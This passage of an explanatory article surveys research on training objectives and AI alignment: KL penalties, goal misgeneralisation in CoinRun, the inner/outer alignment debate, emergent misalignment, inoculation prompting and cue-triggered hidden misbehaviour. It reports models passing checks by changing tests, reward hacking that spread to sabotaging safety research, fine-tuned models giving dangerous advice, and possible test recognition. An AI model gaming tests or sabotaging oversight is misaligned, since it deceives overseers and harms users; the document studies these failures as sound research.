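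Some developers have dropped the penalty. Yu and colleagues (2025) removed it in *DAPO* when training a language model on mathematics, because they expected long chains of reasoning to take the model far from its starting point anyway. They also changed several other parts of the training method, so their good results do not show what effect removing the penalty had.

Other papers have kept the penalty. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) retains it to limit drift and to stabilise training when checkable problems are scarce. *GuirlVG* (2025), which trains a model to locate items on a computer screen, found that results were sensitive to β and that tuning it clearly improved them. The best results came from a penalty that grew with the reward.

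*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a more dramatic effect. On tasks where rewards were rare and came only at the end, removing the KL term from GRPO, a standard method, made the error rate rise during training instead of fall. However, that term kept the model close to the recent version that had generated the answers, not to the original model. It limited how much the model changed between batches of new answers, but not how far it could move over a long run. The result shows that large steps can be harmful even with an accurate reward, but not that the model has to stay near its starting point.

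The result of an automated check is also only an estimate of what developers want. As Marklund and colleagues mention, a coding agent can pass its tests by changing them. Learning to exploit rewards in this way can affect a model's behaviour well beyond the original task.

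## Learned goals that differ from the intended one

In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system learns the wrong goal and competently pursues it in new conditions. This can happen even when the reward is correct. Unlike a penalty or early stopping, this departure from the objective is unintended, and it may not show in the training score.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

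The agents learned to finish these levels reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

The reward matched the researchers' intended goal exactly. But an agent that runs to the right earns as much on the training levels as one that looks for the coin, so neither the training reward nor a test on held-out levels of the same kind could distinguish the two goals. Jumping badly reduced the agent's reward on many levels, but ignoring the coin never did. This is underspecification again, but here the data leave the agent's goal undetermined. Running right also appears to have been easier to learn.

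Misplacing the coin in 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer, and more variation reduced it further. If an agent that ignores the coin still bumps into half of the misplaced ones, it misses the coin on 1% of training levels, which lowers its average reward by 0.1 points per level. This small difference in reward pushes training towards agents that pursue the coin.

How much developers need to vary the training examples differs from task to task. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the agents still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training. The agents kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large, even though going straight to the corner no longer always worked.

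It is also hard to say exactly which goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agents had one component that chose the moves and another that predicted future reward. The predictions were high near the end wall, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right in all 114 cases where it got that far, even though the predicted reward was highest just before the wall. The first component had apparently learned "go right" and the second "get to the wall", rather than "get the coin".

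### Competent and incompetent failures

An agent that gets stuck in a new level has failed in a more ordinary way. Langosco and colleagues tell the two failures apart by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent is pursuing some goal, or it is a "device" that responds to what it sees by fixed rules that nobody has optimised. If the reward is low but the goal-pursuing explanation makes the path more probable, the agent has misgeneralised its goal.

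The method was tested on simulated paths in a grid. For paths that led to the goal's old position, the average negative log-probability was 14.1 under the goal explanation and 30 under the device explanation. The difference of 15.9 makes the goal explanation about 8 million times more probable. For paths that wandered, the figures were 72 and 69, which favours the device explanation by a factor of about 20. The method needs a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, so it is hard to use outside such small examples.

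Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. In one of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and learned to do so by following an expert bot. When they then paired it with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot and was penalised repeatedly, although its observations included its past reward. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck. Getting stuck usually earns about zero reward, so competently following the wrong bot was the worse failure.

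The same thing can happen without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten examples of working out sums such as x + y − 3 by asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had two unknowns. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it tended to ask "What's 6?" before answering. The examples were consistent both with asking only for unknown values and with always asking a question before answering.

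In another of their games, agents earned points for apples and lost points when monsters caught them. Shields earned no points but protected agents from the monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around them, and they learned to collect shields. In 200-step episodes, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, so they missed apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem. Unlike in CoinRun, the short episodes contained evidence about the right goal, because apples earned points and shields never did. But collecting unnecessary shields lowered the score so little in 25 steps that agents that did so could still do well.

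### Whether full optimisation would cure it

Alignment researchers often divide the problem into *outer alignment* (whether the objective is right) and *inner alignment* (whether the trained system pursues that objective). CoinRun looks like an inner alignment failure, since the reward was right but the agent pursued something else.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* that many such cases are outer failures. He counts an objective as outer-aligned only if every system that does well in training also does well in use. If a trained system then behaves badly, there are two possibilities:

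- It had the best possible training score. In that case the objective, as measured in the training environment, gave top marks to a bad system, so outer alignment failed.
- It did not have the best possible score. In that case a better system existed and the optimiser failed to find it.

If outer alignment holds, then full optimisation would remove every inner failure. Wentworth illustrates this with human evolution, which he treats as training for reproduction in the ancestral environment. Birth control pills did not exist there, so wanting them did not reduce reproduction, and he calls that desire an outer failure. Masturbation did exist, and he presumes it slightly reduced reproduction, so he attributes it to imperfect optimisation. (One commenter doubted this and suggested it might have health benefits.) For Wentworth, the real inner problem is a learned system that exploits weaknesses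 in the optimiser. Some genes do this by biasing inheritance in their own favour, even though they make the organism less fit.

One critic replied that training conditions never match conditions of use exactly, so Wentworth's definition would make almost every problem that first appears in use an outer failure, even though researchers had coined "inner alignment" for this kind of generalisation failure. Wentworth answered that the conditions need not match, as long as training produces systems robust to the changes that matter. Another commenter gave an example in which every training input carries an extra 0 and every input in use carries an extra 1. A system that behaves well only when it sees a 0 has a perfect training score, so by this definition adding the digit is enough to cause an outer failure.

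Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the distinction, prefers to judge the objective on its own. He calls an objective outer-aligned if every model that is optimal for it would behave well given perfect optimisation and unlimited data, including data from deployment. A commenter's example shows why this is useful. Suppose an agent should find the exit of a maze, and every exit in the training mazes is red. A reward for reaching red objects needs to be replaced, because exits elsewhere may be blue. If the agent is instead rewarded for reaching the exit, the reward is correct, but the agent may still learn to look for red things. Fixing that requires different training mazes.

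Wentworth objected that unlimited training data do not remove the problem if their proportions differ from those met in use. Suppose 30% of medical scans with a certain appearance come from cancer patients in the training data, but 60% do in use. The most accurate answer for those scans is "no cancer" in training and "cancer" in use, however many scans the developers collect. Hubinger replied that for reinforcement learning he could require the policy to be optimal in the environment it actually meets. Wentworth accepted that as a valid definition but restated his claim that a right objective, no generalisation error and full optimisation are together enough for alignment, and that generalisation error is a problem whether or not the learned system has goals of its own.

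After that restatement, the two sides mostly agree on the logic. In the terms used for the insect classifier, running right departs from the intended objective but not from the estimated one (the reward on the training levels). Full optimisation can remove only departures from the estimated objective. It could help in the 25-step monster game, where pursuing the intended goal earns slightly more reward, but not in CoinRun, where pursuing either goal earns the same.

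Wentworth's original premise is also very hard to meet, because it requires *every* system with a high training score to do well in use. A large network has many parameter settings that fit a finite sample perfectly and fail on new cases, so the premise is false for most networks that people train. If the estimated objective contains noise, further optimisation can also increase the error on new cases. So although his argument is valid, it gives developers little reason to optimise harder. In cases like CoinRun, they would do better to change the levels or the biases of the learning method, and his critics would also accept this.

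An agent that has learned the wrong goal may not need new rewards to learn the right one. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent which kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, with no reward information there, generalised to the right goal. Its developers still had to let it see those levels.

### Narrow training that spreads

In CoinRun the training data were correct but incomplete. When the data also contain a flaw, a language model can learn misbehaviour that goes far beyond it. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on coding tasks in which the assistant wrote unrequested insecure code without warning the user. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

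OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) found the same effect after fine-tuning on wrong answers in any one of many narrow subjects, but not after fine-tuning on correct ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, a version of GPT-4o trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the grader rewarded wrong answers or vulnerable code. The effect was stronger in a version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

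*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites later work that reproduced the effect in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. The training data do not have to be harmful. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced some emergent misalignment by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as liking solos on an out-of-tune recorder. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect.

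A model that wrote insecure code whenever someone asked for code and behaved well everywhere else would fit the training data just as well, so the data don't determine how the model behaves on other tasks, just as the CoinRun levels didn't determine which goal the agent learned. OpenAI proposes that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model already learned from its original training text. Its researchers broke down GPT-4o's internal activity into thousands of patterns and found one that became more active after training on wrong answers. In ordinary text, this pattern was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model made the model misbehave, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misbehaviour by varying amounts. The pattern therefore helps cause the misbehaviour, but steering a model this way is crude, and strong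 steering sometimes made the answers incoherent.

Changing the course of training may not be enough to stop misbehaviour from spreading beyond the fine-tuning task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow data set, looking for a solution that fitted equally well but misbehaved less elsewhere. They found no convincing one, but their search covered only this task, so better solutions may exist. The misbehaviour was uneven across test questions, and a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how it would answer afterwards. Researchers have also studied adding a KL penalty to the training loss to keep the model's general behaviour close to the original.

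These experiments use deliberately bad training data. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study closer to ordinary practice. They gave models factual information about ways to cheat on tests, then trained them by reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating was possible. According to Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues' summary in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, the models reliably learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research.

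Both kinds of fault appear in that study. The reward function was wrong because it scored cheating highly, so cheating brought the models closer to the optimum of the estimated objective. But the models also sabotaged safety research, which was not rewarded, because of the way they generalised from cheating. Fitting a flawed reward closely therefore does more harm than the flaw alone would suggest.

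### Asking for the flaw during training

Developers can reduce the spread by correcting the data or the reward, but that is often expensive. With *inoculation prompting*, they instead keep the flawed answers and add a request for the flaw to each training prompt. They fine-tune the model on these prompts and answers, then leave the request out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on programming solutions that hard-coded the answer to the one test shown in the prompt. Normally, a model trained on such solutions learns to cheat too. The researchers added an instruction to each training prompt, for example to write code that passes the test shown but fails on anything else. When tested without the instruction, the model cheated less and wrote more correct solutions than one trained without it. With two of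 the four instructions, it also wrote more correct solutions than it had before fine-tuning. All the training examples were cheats, but the model could still learn correct syntax and how to follow instructions from them.

In a second experiment, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings in training but tended to have lower ones in the test. This shortcut is the same kind of fault as the leafy backgrounds in the insect photographs, and a model that learned it did badly in the test. The best inoculation prompt, an instruction during training to use the shortcut, recovered most of the lost accuracy. Developers can use this remedy only if they know about the shortcut and can describe it.

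Tan and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment. They added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts for insecure code, for cheating and for unpopular tastes. When the line was removed after training, the models misbehaved much less in general in all three cases, but they had still learned the narrow behaviour. In a simpler test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with the line "You always speak in Spanish" later answered in English but still often used capitals.

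Their explanation is that the added line makes the flawed answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the model chooses between a good answer and a flawed one, and gives the flawed one probability p. Training on the flawed answer minimises −ln p, and the gradient that raises the model's internal score for that answer has size 1 − p. If p is 0.01 under the normal prompt and the added line raises it to 0.9, the gradient falls from 0.99 to 0.1.

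Several results fit this explanation. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that drew out the flaw more strongly before fine-tuning usually worked better as inoculations, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of their five cases. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that it writes in capitals when its name is Alice and in Spanish when its name is Bob. Prompts that relied on this knowledge worked as inoculations only after this training.

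The fifth case fits less well, because none of the prompts made the small Qwen model cheat, yet training with them still reduced cheating. The prompts might have raised the probability of cheating from, say, one in a million to one in ten thousand, which an ordinary sample of answers wouldn't reveal, but nobody has shown this. Whatever the explanation, the result means that developers can't always pick a good prompt by checking how strongly it draws out the flaw.

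Inoculation can also depend on small differences in wording. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on mathematics conversations in which the user was always right, which taught it to agree with users who were wrong. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this habit, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" was much less effective. Inoculation on clean data did not significantly harm performance, although the model became worse at following instructions in one of two tests.

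Unlike early stopping and penalties, inoculation changes what the flawed answers are evidence for, and the model can still fit every one of them. An answer that cheats under a normal prompt suggests an assistant that cheats, but if the prompt asked for cheating, the same answer suggests an assistant that follows instructions.

### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

The good results might partly reflect which prompts researchers tested. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the usual tests for emergent misalignment with prompts that resembled the training data. They tested three remedies: diluting the bad data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. Each remedy worked on the usual questions but left some misbehaviour that appeared only when the prompt contained the right cue.

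To test dilution, they mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. As a cue, they asked the models to write their answers inside a Python code template. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Model | Usual questions, up to 90% insecure code | With template, 20% insecure code | With template, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
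| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

On the usual questions, even a model trained on 90% insecure code looked almost entirely safe. With the template, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% hardly reduced GPT-4o's misbehaviour, and models trained on only 5% insecure code still showed some.

The cue can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were recipes for fish dishes that contained poison, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer to a user who was bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

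This makes it harder to interpret one of OpenAI's more hopeful results. OpenAI took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on just 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0%. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 examples of helpful conversation for the same purpose, and their models could still misbehave when a prompt contained a cue related to code. The two studies used different data for the repair, so they do not directly conflict. But a score of 0% on general questions does not show that the repair is complete.

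With inoculation, the added line itself became a cue, as did harmless lines of a similar form and even some that said the opposite. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that the line "You write insecure code" could bring back broad misbehaviour in their inoculated models, but could not explain why. The problem was smaller but still present when the model had written the training answers itself or when the answers included its reasoning. Anthropic has used inoculation in reinforcement learning for its own products, and that training probably has both features.

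All three remedies also tended to reduce misbehaviour when the cue was present, so Dubiński and colleagues still think they may be worth using. Their experiments were small and artificial, but the hidden misbehaviour appeared when the training data contained a few bad examples among many good ones, as real training data easily could.

### Good behaviour can spread too

If a narrow flaw can change a model's general character, narrow training in good behaviour might do so as well. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with reinforcement learning. They described 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model generate difficult conversations about them in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering. These conversations, each with criteria for scoring the answer, replaced 5% of a model's usual training data. A comparison model had the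 same starting point and amount of computation, but trained only on the usual data.

On new conversations of the same kind, the average score rose from 0.41 to 0.61. The researchers also ran 53 other tests, on topics including deception, cheating, safety and health advice. The new model did better on 44 of them, and its scores across all 53 rose by an average of 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

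Many of those tests measure something close to the trained traits, so the stronger evidence comes from a model trained only on health conversations. It did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. When a programming task was impossible to do honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. But on the test based on Betley and colleagues' work, its score rose only from 0.84 to 0.88, which could easily be chance.

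Jagadeesh and colleagues then kept the conversations from the main experiment but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. The resulting model did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests, while the original method improved results on seven. The benefit therefore came from what the reward measured, not from the conversations themselves. As with the 2% of varied levels in CoinRun, a small share of training made a large difference because it scored something the rest of training had left undetermined.

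The new model might have improved its scores just by refusing more often. Its refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. But it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the comparison included only questions that both models had answered.

The new model might also have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. Sixteen of the 53 tests used material from real conversations with users, which should be harder for a model to recognise as a test. The new model did better on 14 of these, but the average gain was only 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 across all 53. The larger figure may therefore overstate how much improvement users would notice.

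Good behaviour also seemed harder to undo. The researchers fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, which normally produces emergent misalignment. On a general test of misalignment, a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning lost 0.36 points, and the model trained on good traits lost 0.08. The comparison was not fair, because only the second model had been through reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that long training of any kind might make a model's existing behaviour harder to change, and warn that this could fix bad traits in place as well as good ones.
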